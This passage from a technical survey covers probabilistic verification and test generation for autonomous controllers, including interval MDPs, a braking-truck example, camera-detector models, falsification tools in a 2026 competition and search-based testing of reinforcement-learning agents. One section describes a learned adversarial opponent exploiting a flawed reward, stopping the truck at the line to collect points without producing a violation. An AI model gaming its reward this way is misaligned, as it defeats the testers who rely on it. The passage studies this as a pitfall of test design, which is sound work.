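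The program can find the worst-case transition probabilities by sorting the successors by violation probability. Suppose an action has three possible successors, with violation probabilities 1, 0.2 and 0 and transition probability intervals [0.01, 0.1], [0.05, 0.3] and [0.5, 0.9]. The program first gives every successor its lower bound, which uses 0.56 of the probability and leaves 0.44. It then raises the worst successor to 0.1 and the next worst to 0.3, and gives the remainder to the last, bringing it to 0.6. The worst-case violation probability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.16.

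This is fast because nature chooses separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. However, rectangularity also lets nature combine choices that no single environment would produce. For example, suppose a robot passes a wall on its left and then a wall on its right. It hits the first if a gust blows left and the second if a gust blows right. If gusts blow left with one fixed but unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot gets through with a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An interval MDP lets nature use 0.6 at the first wall and 0.4 at the second, so its lower bound is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Models without rectangularity avoid this pessimism, but *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that they are harder to solve. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*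 (2024) proves that, in general, step-by-step recursion works only if nature's choices are independent at least between states.

### The truck with an uncertain failure rate

Take the truck at v = 3 and d = 5, with a controller that brakes until it stops, and let each brake command fail independently with probability p. A failure at speed 3 makes the accident certain, so the state after it has the value 1. The others follow by working backwards from the end of the line:

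| State | Probability of running off the end | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1, d = 0 | p | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| v = 1, d = 2 | p³ | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| v = 2, d = 1 | p + (1 − p) p | 0.0199 | 0.19 |
| v = 2, d = 3 | p (2p − p²) + (1 − p) p³ | 0.0002 | 0.0199 |
| v = 3, d = 5 | p + (1 − p)(2p² − p⁴) | 0.0102 | 0.1179 |

A failed command always leads to a worse state than a successful one, so the failure probability is 0.1 at every step in the worst case and 0.01 at every step in the best. The probability of passing the end therefore lies between about 1.0 and 11.8 per cent. Failure of the first command, at speed 3, contributes 10 of the 11.8 percentage points.

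The upper bound holds even if the failure rate changes from step to step. The 11.8 per cent therefore also covers brakes that get worse during a run, provided that their failure rate never exceeds 0.1, whatever has happened before.

### Confidence in the model and safety within it

The truck's result contains two probabilities, 95 per cent and 11.8 per cent, which describe different things. The 95 per cent is the confidence that the interval contains the true failure rate, and it depends on which log the engineers happened to collect. The 11.8 per cent is a bound on how often the truck runs off the end if the interval does contain that rate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep them apart by nesting one inside the other:

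$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\;\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{the run is safe}) \ge 1-\beta\;\Bigr] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the truck, α is 0.05 and β is 0.118. If the log was unrepresentative and the true rate is 0.2, every run carries the higher risk, so the engineers will not notice the error as an occasional bad run.

A tester can raise the confidence level by accepting a looser bound on the worst case. At 99 per cent confidence, the same log gives an upper end of 0.121 for the failure probability instead of 0.1, and the worst-case probability of running off rises to 14.6 per cent. More data allows both higher confidence and a tighter bound. With 40 failures in 1,000 commands, the upper end at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.054, and the worst-case probability falls to 6.0 per cent.

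Peper and colleagues built such a model for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from pictures of the scene. They divide position and speed into 37 × 29 = 1,073 cells and the network's error into 11 ranges, which gives up to 11,803 probabilities to estimate. Their published algorithm divides α among the 11 error ranges within a cell but not among the cells. A joint guarantee for the whole model would need a finer division of α, by the argument about 20 intervals. They also check whether a model still fits after the surroundings change, which is discussed in the section "Whether a guarantee holds in a different environment".

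*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) drops the requirement that the intervals contain the true probabilities. It uses an interval MDP only to design a controller, and estimates the controller's risk from data. This avoids the caution that the requirement causes, but the interval MDP alone no longer supports a safety proof.

### When a cell contains many states

The truck has whole-number speeds and distances, so the same state can occur repeatedly in a log. A real vehicle almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the tester has to group nearby states into cells and count the moves between cells. However, two states in one cell may behave differently. A confidence interval for the cell describes an average over the recorded states, and that average may look safe even when part of the cell is dangerous.

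*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how much the next state can change per unit change in the present one. Suppose a cell is 1 metre wide, a recording starts at its centre, and the constant is 1.2. From anywhere in the cell, under the same random disturbance and the same input, the next position lies within 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 metres of the recorded one. The method draws a box of this size around each recorded outcome. Boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell count towards the lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and every box that touches the cell counts towards the upper bound. Clopper-Pearson intervals around the two counts, with the confidence divided over the whole model, hold for every state in the starting cell.

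The boxes can touch cells that no recorded run entered. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that transitions into these cells get probability intervals that start at zero. Some algorithms cannot handle such intervals because they first compute which states can reach which, and the result depends on which transitions exist. Suilen and colleagues therefore require a lower bound above zero for every possible transition, although they mention statistical methods that do not need one.

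The number of intervals grows quickly with the number of variables. With four variables and ten ranges for each, a full table has 10,000 starting cells and as many targets, which makes 200 million bounds per action. Nazeri and colleagues estimate each variable separately, which needs only 800,000. They tested this approach on systems including a pendulum, a unicycle and a four-dimensional planar robot. Compared with a method that uses the full table, it certified success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher and needed up to 23 times less memory.

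Estimating the variables separately is valid only if independent disturbances affect them. In the truck, one brake failure changes both speed and distance. If each changes with probability 0.1 and the model treats the changes as independent, it assigns a probability of 0.01 to both changing, when the true probability is 0.1. Changing coordinates can sometimes restore independence, as Nazeri and colleagues remark, and it does for the truck. The new distance is always the old distance d minus the new speed, so the new speed and new distance add up to d whether or not the brakes work. A model that uses v and v + d as its variables, where v is the speed, therefore has only one random component.

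### A detector that may miss the obstacle

A camera-based system adds a component whose behaviour cannot be described with a short list of outcomes. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study an emergency braking system for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only while a neural network, YOLO11, detects the obstacle in the camera image. A run is safe if the car never comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. They model the controller and the car's motion with an ordinary over-approximation and use the interval MDP only for the detector. Their error model has one unknown for each distance range, the probability that the network detects the obstacle.

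Two additions make the model conservative. First, each distance range, or bin, gets a Clopper-Pearson interval for its detection rate, with the confidence divided among all the bins. Second, the method widens each interval to allow for changes in detection probability within the bin. It fits a smooth S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measures how much the curve rises or falls across the bin, and extends the interval by that amount at both ends. Each end needs the full amount because the bin's average could lie anywhere between its lowest and highest detection probability.

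The method was tested with YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The data for the model came from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which yielded 181,000 pictures with known distances. As a check, the braking system drove 500 runs from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of them, so the true crash probability lies between 62 and 70 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At every bin width tried, the model's range for the crash probability contained this whole interval. Without the widening step, the ranges were right only for narrow bins. The ranges from an earlier method, which uses the raw detection rates, never contained the true value.

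Cleaveland and colleagues call their bounds "quite conservative" for wide bins. A simpler experiment of theirs, with an artificial detector, shows how loose the detection intervals become. This detector sees an obstacle at distance x with probability 1/(1 + e^{0.1(x − 35)}), which is one half at 35 metres. Even with unlimited data spread evenly over each bin, the intervals would be:

| Bin | True detection probabilities | Interval after widening |
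|---|---|---|
| 32.5 to 37.5 metres | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 25 to 45 metres | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.04 to 0.96 |

The interval for the wide bin is so broad that it allows almost any detector, even one that detects almost nothing. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer pictures, so its confidence interval is larger. In the artificial experiment, 70 per cent of the widening was still enough to contain the true safety probability, but the proof holds only for the full amount.

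The proof also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability does. A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall, so if glare blinds the camera at around 40 metres and nowhere else, the curve will smooth over the dip and the widening may be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theoretical analysis for later work.

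### Learning the states as well as the probabilities

Automata learning derives the states from recorded runs, whereas all the methods above need someone to decide in advance how to divide them up. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, which starts from recorded runs of an existing controller and needs no knowledge of the dynamics. If there are many measurements, CASTLE first compresses them to a few informative quantities. It then groups similar measurements into 128 to 512 clusters.

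A learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, then arranges the runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It merges two points of the tree if what happens after them is not statistically different. One cluster can therefore become several states of the model if what follows depends on how the run reached it. For the truck, the algorithm could separate "speed 2 after a failure" from "speed 2 without a failure" if the log contains enough of both. With few recordings, the test finds no difference, so the algorithm merges them.

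The first model is usually inaccurate, so CASTLE collects more data where it is likely to be useful. A model checker computes the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal in the current model. CASTLE runs this policy in the real environment for 50 episodes, adds the recordings to its data and learns a new model. Tappler and colleagues started from 2,500 recorded runs per task and repeated the cycle 15 or 25 times, which took 60 to 90 minutes on a laptop.

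| Task | States in the model | Performance of the policy computed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum) | 472 | reached the target within 100 steps in 42% of runs, within 130 steps in 82% |
| Lunar Lander | 1,122 | landed in 81% of runs |
| Mountain Car | 363 | average score −136, against −110 for the network that supplied the recordings |
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 213 | average score 195, which counts as solving the task |

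The recordings contained between 210,000 and 560,000 measurements, nearly all different, so models this small condense the data considerably. The results for Acrobot and Lunar Lander used features chosen by hand. When the features were chosen automatically, the success rate fell to 4 per cent for Acrobot (35 per cent within 130 steps) and 35 per cent for Lunar Lander.

These figures show that the models are good enough for planning, which is a weaker requirement than bounding the risk of a violation. The learned probabilities are single estimates without intervals. The extra sampling follows policies designed to succeed, so it adds little data about the rare states in which another controller might fail. A tester could adapt the method by sampling near failures and computing intervals from the final counts, but would still have to account for using the same data to choose the states.

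### Where the recordings mislead

If the log contains no brake command at speed 3, the formulas of Nazeri and colleagues give the interval from 0 to 1 for that speed. The worst case for the truck at v = 3 is then certain failure, which is a correct but useless result. The published algorithm of Peper and colleagues calculates intervals only for combinations of state and estimate that occur in the data, so a tester who uses it has to add the missing intervals by hand.

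Pooling all speeds avoids the empty cell by assuming that speed does not affect the failure rate. Suppose ten of the 100 commands came at speed 3 and all four failures were among them. The 95 per cent interval for the failure probability at speed 3 is then 12 to 74 per cent. Every failure at that speed is fatal in this example, so even the lower end of the interval exceeds the pooled model's worst case of 11.8 per cent.

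Counting also treats every recorded command as independent evidence. If the 100 commands came from ten runs and all four failures happened in the same run, perhaps because the brakes were wet that day, the log contains one bad run in ten. The 95 per cent interval for the share of bad runs is then 0.3 to 44.5 per cent. The problem is acute with camera data. In the experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues, each run contributed about nine successive pictures to a 5-metre bin, and successive pictures of the same car look much alike. Intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow, although the wide safety margins may have compensated.

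Because the counts are separate for each state and action, any controller can supply the data unless the state leaves out something that the controller influences. Suppose each run in the truck's log contains a single brake command, and a brake that fails stays broken for the rest of the run. The interval from 0.01 to 0.1 is then right for the first command. But the controller under test brakes repeatedly and stays on the line only if its first three commands all work. At a failure rate of 0.1, it runs off with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent, more than twice the supposed worst case.

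Adding a variable for "the brakes have already failed in this run" repairs the model. The log has no data on commands after a failure, so the interval for their failure probability is 0 to 1, and the worst case uses 1. The worst case for the whole run becomes 27.1 per cent, which is correct for these brakes. A tester would know to add the variable only if they already suspected that earlier failures matter, or if longer recorded runs or a monitor (see "Runtime monitors that watch the environment model") showed that the model was wrong.

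Cleaveland and colleagues recorded their camera images at a steady 6 metres per second but used them to evaluate a car that brakes from 20 metres per second. Their model assumes that detection depends only on distance, so it omits the change in the camera's view when hard braking tips the car forward.

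## Generating test cases that make the controller fail

Finding a single failing run takes less preparation than bounding the risk with an interval MDP, which requires dividing the environment into states and collecting data on them. The tester needs a simulator that can run the controller, a list of what may vary in the environment, and a method for choosing the next run.

A failure in the simulator is evidence that the controller could fail in reality only if the real environment can do what the simulator did. The same is true of failures found with an over-approximation.

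### Letting robustness lead the search

With u again standing for everything the tester may vary within a set U, falsification looks for the input with the lowest robustness,

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \rho(\varphi,\, \text{trace}(u)),$$

and stops as soon as it finds a value below 0.

For the truck and the controller under test, u lists which brake commands fail, and the robustness of the safety property is the smallest distance in the run:

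| Brake failures | Robustness |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| one at speed 1 | 1 |
| one at speed 2 | 0 |
| one at speed 3 | −1 |

When a program starts with perfect brakes and tries each single failure, every failure lowers the score, and the one that sends the truck off the end lowers it the most.

The advantage of guidance is easier to see with a safer controller, such as the one that always has 9 cells left when it reaches speed 3. It has 6 cells to spare, so a violation takes at least three failures. Let u fix the outcomes of the first eight brake commands. The program runs the truck without failures (score 6), then tries each of the eight single failures and keeps the one with the lowest score, a failure of the first command (score 3). It then tries adding each of the other seven failures to that one. The lowest score comes from adding a failure of the second command, which the truck now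 also receives at speed 3 (score 0). The next run adds a failure of the third command and scores −3, so the search finds a violation after 1 + 8 + 7 + 1 = 17 runs.

If each command fails independently with probability 0.1, this truck runs off the end in 0.39 per cent of runs, so random testing needs about 258 runs on average to find a violation. But the tester can use unrealistic failure rates. If each command fails with probability one half, 37 per cent of runs end in a violation, and random testing needs fewer than three on average. Random sampling is therefore hard to beat when violations are common among the runs the tester samples, however rare they are in operation.

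*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools in the latest round of a yearly competition. The test inputs are mostly signals that vary over time, which a tool has to reduce to a finite list of numbers. In the "chasing cars" benchmark, the tester controls the throttle and brake of the leading car for 100 seconds, and four other cars follow by fixed rules. If each control may change every five seconds, u consists of 40 numbers. Some tools adjust these numbers by simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse score so that the search doesn't get stuck. Others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next input to test.

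The choice of u determines which unknowns the search covers. A signal that changes every five seconds cannot represent a brake that fails for half a second. In the competition's fuel-control benchmark, the organisers disable faults by scheduling them after the end of the run, so no tool can find a violation that depends on a fault. All the tools also take the simulator's equations as given, so they cannot find hazards missing from those equations, such as the sloping track.

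### Requirements that give the search no direction

Suppose the truck switches to an emergency mode after the third failed brake command in a run, and the requirement is that it never enters this mode. The mode is either on or off, so the robustness has only two values, say 1 and −1. Runs with fewer than three failures all score 1. The program above would try all eight single failures and get the same score for each, so the scores would give it no basis for choosing among them.

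Rewriting the requirement as "the number of failures never exceeds 2" gives the search a direction again, because the score then drops from 2 to 1, 0 and −1 as the number of failures rises from zero to three. This works only if the tester knows what causes the mode and can read the failure count from the simulator.

The competition has a similar problem in its automatic-transmission benchmark, where the car must stay in a gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The tool ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand, and its team weights each by how much they trust it. For first and fourth gear they gave robustness a weight of zero. Their score for first gear favours runs whose first three throttle settings are close to 35, 0 and 50 per cent, a pattern they found by reverse-engineering the model.

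The hand-written scores had mixed success. When the participants could choose the shape of the input signals, ATheNA found violations for first gear in 5 of 10 trials, compared with 1 for random sampling. For fourth gear, ATheNA found none while random sampling succeeded in 3 trials, so a wrong idea of where the violation lies can be worse than no guidance.

Robustness can also mislead when a requirement combines different units. Another transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below speed 35 for the first four seconds. A violation needs a slow engine and a fast car. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of two numbers, the margin by which A fails and the margin by which B holds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 30, these are 400 and 5, so the score is 400. Raising the car's speed to 34 leaves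 the score unchanged. The car's speed therefore doesn't guide the search until the engine's peak has fallen almost to 3,000. ForeSee, another of the tools, avoids comparing the two margins by using a tree search to choose one part of the formula at a time and lowering the robustness of that part.

### Starting from states where one mistake is fatal

A controller may pass thousands of runs because it rarely enters a difficult state. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) therefore put the controller into difficult states and let it try to get out. They call a state bad if every policy reaches an unsafe state from there with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but some action in it can lead to a bad state.

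On the truck's safe trace, all three moving states after the acceleration are boundary states. At v = 3 and d = 5, a failed brake command leads to v = 3 and d = 2, where the truck can't stop in time even with perfect brakes. At v = 2 and d = 3, accelerating leads to v = 3 and d = 0. At v = 1 and d = 2, accelerating leads to v = 2 and d = 0, where the truck still needs one cell to stop.

The method finds boundary states without a model of the environment, using a depth-first search in the simulator. The search tries actions, backtracks one step when it reaches an unsafe state, and ends when it completes the task. The successful sequence is the reference trace, and the boundary states are the states on it where the search had to backtrack.

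The search repeats every action because outcomes are random. For an outcome of probability p to occur at least once with confidence c, the search needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 90 per cent. That confidence applies to a single outcome, so if the search needs ten such outcomes in ten different places, 22 repetitions of each action give only a 35 per cent chance that all ten occur.

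Each test replays the reference trace up to a chosen point and then hands control to the agent. The simplest set of tests hands over exactly at the boundary states. A second set also hands over a few steps before and after them. A third goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before handing over. With the truck's three actions and k = 2, the third set would have nine tests per boundary state.

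Tappler and colleagues tested agents that had learned to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* They ran each test ten times, and an agent failed if it lost a life within 40 steps of taking over. The agent with the largest choice of moves failed about 38 per cent of the simple tests. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10 per cent. Tests that handed over control near the boundary states found failures at two places where the simple tests had found none. The agents had most trouble late in the level, in parts they had explored less during training.

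The tester here varies the state in which the agent takes over, but leaves everything that happens afterwards to chance. If a violation requires an event with a probability of 1 in 100, ten repetitions will probably miss it.

The replayed actions can also put a controller in a state it would never have reached by itself. Suppose the reference driver holds the truck at speed 2 until d = 6 and then accelerates, which gives v = 3 and d = 3. Any brake failure from that state is fatal. The controller under test reaches speed 3 only at d = 5, so a failure in this test matters only if something else, such as a human driver, can hand over the truck in that state. The section "Deciding whether a failure was avoidable" covers the separate problem of whether any controller could have avoided the failure.

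### Breeding new runs from old ones

Fuzzing means running a program on many mutated inputs. To fuzz a sequence of decisions, a program inserts, removes or changes some of the actions in a recorded run and executes the result. A genetic algorithm repeats this over many generations, favoring parents with high fitness scores.

Tappler and colleagues fuzzed their reference trace for 50 generations of 50 action sequences. Their fitness score rewarded progress in the game, speed and visits to new states, with the largest weight on new states. To measure performance, they had the agent take over at various points along the fuzzed runs and compared its reward with what the fuzzed sequence earned from the same point. No agent with little training came close to the reward of the fuzzed runs. The fuzzing took a few hours on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster. A tester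 looking for violations could keep the reward for new states and replace the reward for progress with one for low robustness.

STARLA, which Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, breeds complete episodes of states and actions and tries to avoid simulating most of them. It needs an agent with a limited set of actions and access to the agent's value estimates, the numbers that predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. It starts from 1,500 or so random runs of the agent and favours episodes by three criteria:

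- The episode earned little reward.
- A classifier, trained on earlier safe and unsafe episodes, predicts a fault.
- The agent was unsure, meaning that its preferred action was only slightly more probable than the next.

STARLA creates new episodes mainly by crossover. It cuts one episode at a random state, looks for a second episode with a similar state, and joins the beginning of the first to the end of the second. Two states count as similar if the agent's value estimates for every action fall into the same ranges. The classifier's input uses the same grouping to record which groups of similar states an episode visits. Occasionally, STARLA also alters a state slightly, as an imprecise sensor might, and runs the agent from there.

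A joined episode may be impossible, because two states that look alike to the agent can behave differently in the environment. STARLA therefore executes the final candidates. If the agent departs from the planned action, STARLA shows it the state from the planned episode instead of the true one. If the agent still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two agents, one balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole) and one driving a weak car (Mountain Car). Leaving a permitted stretch of track counted as a fault. The table gives the average number of faulty episodes for equal numbers of executed episodes, first excluding the starting runs from the executed episodes and then including them.

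| Task and budget | STARLA | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, 5,441 episodes | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole, 6,941 episodes, starting runs included | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, 2,948 episodes | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, 4,448 episodes, starting runs included | 657 | 591 |

The improvement ranges from 11 to 32 per cent and is statistically significant. But these agents failed often. Random testing found a fault in one of every three Cart-Pole episodes and one of every eight Mountain Car episodes. The results provide little evidence about a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs, because the classifier would have almost no faulty episodes to learn from.

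Zolfagharian and colleagues justify replacing states on the grounds that the true and planned states are similar. The cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94 per cent of the deviations for Cart-Pole and 99 per cent for Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so it can be small even when one state is safe and the other is not. For example, the truck states v = 3, d = 5 and v = 3, d = 2 have a cosine distance of 0.10, yet the truck can still stop in the first and not in the second. A fault that appears only after such a replacement is a fault under a sensor error, so the tester has to decide whether the real sensors could make that error.

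### Opponents that learn

A second learned agent can play the role of the environment. At every step it observes the state and chooses the disturbance, and it is rewarded for bringing the controller closer to a violation. After training, it can react to what the controller does, unlike a list of brake failures fixed before the run starts.

CRLFal, a newcomer in the 2026 competition, works this way. Its opponent has two neural networks, one that picks the next input and one that estimates the reward that choice will bring. Robustness alone would be a poor reward, because a single number for a long run does not show which step was responsible. After each step, CRLFal instead uses the partial trace to compute how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. For the truck, an opponent with this reward could learn from its first run that a failure at speed 3 does more harm than one at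 speed 1.

The opponent's reward needs careful design, because the opponent can exploit flaws in it just as the controller can exploit flaws in its own. Suppose the truck's opponent earns 10 − d points at every step, where d is the truck's distance from the end of the line, and a run ends after eight steps or as soon as the truck leaves the line. One failure at speed 3 takes the distance through 5, 2, 0 and −1, which earns 5 + 8 + 10 + 11 = 34 points. One failure at speed 2 stops the truck exactly at the end of the line, where the opponent earns 10 points a step until the run ends, for a total of 71. The opponent will therefore learn to stop the truck there, and the tester will see no violation. Adding a large bonus for a violation, or basing the reward on the smallest distance in the whole run, removes this incentive.

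Adaptive stress testing adds a preference for likely disturbances, so that the opponent looks for the most probable failure. Suppose brake commands fail with probability 0.0001 at speed 3 and 0.1 at lower speeds. The truck leaves the line after a single failure at speed 3, or after one at speed 2 followed by one at speed 1. The second sequence is a hundred times more probable. The method needs a probability for each disturbance. If these probabilities are wrong, the violations it finds still occur in the simulator, but they may not be the ones that engineers should fix first.

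### Results from the 2026 competition

The organisers asked for ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations each. They also ran a baseline that samples inputs at random. The table shows how many trials found a violation when the format of the input signals was fixed. The average number of simulations in the successful trials is in brackets. ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to a few runs, searches that model for failures, and checks them on the original. If a failure is spurious, it refines the approximation.

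| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (86) | 10 (41) |
| With a slow engine, car stays below speed 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) |
| All five chasing cars keep their distance for 50 seconds | 6 (397) | 8 (231) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) |
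| Last two chasing cars regularly keep at least 8 apart for 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) |

Random sampling found a violation in every trial for nine of the ten transmission requirements, so success on those is weak evidence that a tool is good. For the first-gear requirement, random sampling succeeded in only one trial when the input signals could take other shapes, so the result depends heavily on the input format. The requirements that random sampling could not violate are a better test, and CRLFal did well on two of them with a limit of only 100 simulations per trial. Its reported results cover only the transmission and the chasing cars. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner because several tools covered only some of the benchmarks and some tools need laborious tuning for each benchmark.

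Another newcomer, GLLMPro, uses a large language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the scores of earlier attempts. In all ten trials, its first simulation broke the speed limit of 120. Full throttle without braking is an obvious guess for anyone who knows what "throttle" and "brake" mean, but an ordinary optimiser works only with unnamed numbers. The transmission benchmark is also about ten years old, so it may have been in the model's training data. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, added five automatically generated models because the field has so few benchmarks. The signals in these models have no everyday meaning, so they are a better test of search without such background knowledge.

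In the steam-condenser benchmark, a recurrent neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. No tool that tried this benchmark found a violation. Part-X, a search method that estimates what share of the possible inputs violates a requirement, gave an upper bound of 0.0027 per cent for the condenser with fixed-format signals. For the requirement that all five chasing cars keep their distance, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero, although it had found a violation in all ten trials. The violating inputs may be too small a share for the method to measure, but a tester who saw only the bound would conclude that there were none (see "What a set of passed tests shows").

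Participants run the tools on their own computers and submit the inputs that caused the violations. The organisers then run these inputs through an independent checker, which tests whether they lie in the permitted range, whether the trace really violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. Several reported violations did not pass:

- FalCAuN examines signals only at certain moments. If a condition has to hold at some time and does so between two of these moments, FalCAuN reports a violation that did not happen.
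- ARIsTEO found fuel-control violations with the throttle just below its limit of 61.2 degrees. The required file format rounded the values up to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid, so the checker rejected inputs that had been valid.
- Part-X reported violations in all ten trials for two fuel-control requirements, and the checker confirmed none.

The checker does not support every model. The 2025 report said the checker covered the five generated models, but the 2026 report lists them as unsupported, along with a model of an F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system. Also, a confirmed violation shows only that the failure occurs in the organisers' copy of the simulator.

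### Test strategies derived from the specification

All the generators described so far learn from running the system. Engineers may want tests before the controller exists, or one set of tests for controllers from several manufacturers. In either case, they have only the specification, which leaves many choices open.

*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey et al., 2018) treats test generation as a game. The tester chooses the system's inputs, and an opponent makes every choice the specification leaves open, including the behaviour of any part of the environment the tester cannot control. A winning strategy for the tester exposes the fault whatever the opponent does.

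One of their examples is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must photograph any car on the farm road that races off as soon as its light turns green. To test the camera, the tester needs such a car, but the specification does not state when the light will change, so no fixed schedule is sure to succeed. The winning strategy keeps the farm road empty until the highway light is green, then sends a car and moves it on as soon as the farm road's light turns green. If the camera takes no picture, it is faulty.

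To define "exposes the fault", let φ be the specification, o the output that the tester observes, and o′ the output before the fault changed it. A formula δ describes the fault, for example "o is permanently off from some moment on". The program looks for a strategy T such that, for every system S,

$$\text{trace}(T, S) \models \bigl(\varphi[o \leftarrow o'] \wedge \delta\bigr) \rightarrow \neg\varphi.$$

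In words, if the system would have met the specification without the fault, and the fault occurs as described, then the observed trace violates the specification. The program first looks for a strategy for faults that occur only once. If there is none, it tries faults that keep recurring, then faults that become permanent, and finally faults present from the start.

In the truck example, a test that reacts to the controller can cause failures that a fixed schedule misses. Suppose one controller accelerates at once from v = 2 and d = 8, and another starts at d = 12 and holds its speed for two steps before doing the same. The schedule "the brakes fail at step 2" sends the first truck off the end but has no effect on the second, which is not braking then. The strategy "the first brake command at speed 3 fails" gives both a robustness of −1. This strategy has no effect on a controller that never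 reaches speed 3, and the specification does not require any controller to reach that speed.

Bloem and colleagues applied their method to software that handles faults in a German satellite, Eu:CROPIS. The software switches between two control units when one reports errors, and puts the satellite into a safe mode if both fail. The strategies the method produced had at most four states each, but computing one took between three minutes and 27 hours. To measure how well the strategies worked, the researchers made small changes to the program, such as deleting a line or replacing "and" with "or", and kept the 73 altered versions that violated the specification.

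| Tests | Faulty versions detected, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Synthesized strategies, 80 steps each | 52 |
| Random inputs, 100 steps | 46 |
| Random inputs, 10,000 steps | 69 |
| Random inputs, 100,000 steps | 69 |
| Strategies and random inputs together | 72 |

Long random tests found more faults than the strategies did. However, the strategies found three faults that random tests missed, even with ten times as many random steps. These faults need a particular sequence of errors and restarts, which random inputs are very unlikely to produce.

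The strategies hold for every implementation but rely on assumptions about the environment. One assumption is that the satellite's power unit carries out every command to switch a control unit off. Eleven of the faulty versions misbehave only if such commands can fail, and the strategies caught two of them. The only fault that both kinds of test missed also involved a power command, in this case one timing out, which the specification does not mention.

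Bloem and colleagues assume that programs are almost correct and that tests for simple faults also reveal complicated ones. These assumptions are harder to justify for a learned controller than for satellite software. They are plausible when a programmer mistypes a condition. But a network that brakes too late on wet tracks differs from a correct controller by more than one stuck output, so a test strategy designed for stuck outputs is not guaranteed to expose the fault.

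Testers can also design a test to elicit a particular behaviour. In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, the organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a vehicle had to reverse and pull forward several times to fit into a parking space. *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) automates this kind of design. The program takes a graph of the agent's possible states and the transitions between them, the agent's goal, and a list of waypoints. It deletes transitions until every route to the goal passes through the waypoints in order.

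The program keeps as many routes as it can, because deleting nearly everything would leave a single route and a trivial test. It counts routes that share no transitions, which is a maximum-flow problem, and uses integer programming to choose the deletions. Badithela and Murray prove that the result restricts the agent as little as possible by this measure.

Here the tester varies only which transitions are blocked, and these stay the same throughout the test. Some tasks have no solution under this restriction. If the first waypoint leads directly to both the goal and the next waypoint, the tester would have to block the way to the goal until the agent has visited the next waypoint and then open it, which requires an environment that reacts to the agent.

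The program also assumes that the tester can block any transition in the graph. In a car park, the tester can do this with a barrier. For the truck, suppose the test should make any controller pass through speed 3. At v = 2 and d = 8, the program would delete the transitions for holding speed and braking, leaving only acceleration. No barrier on the track can block those two transitions, and disabling the brakes would still let the truck hold its speed.

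## Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

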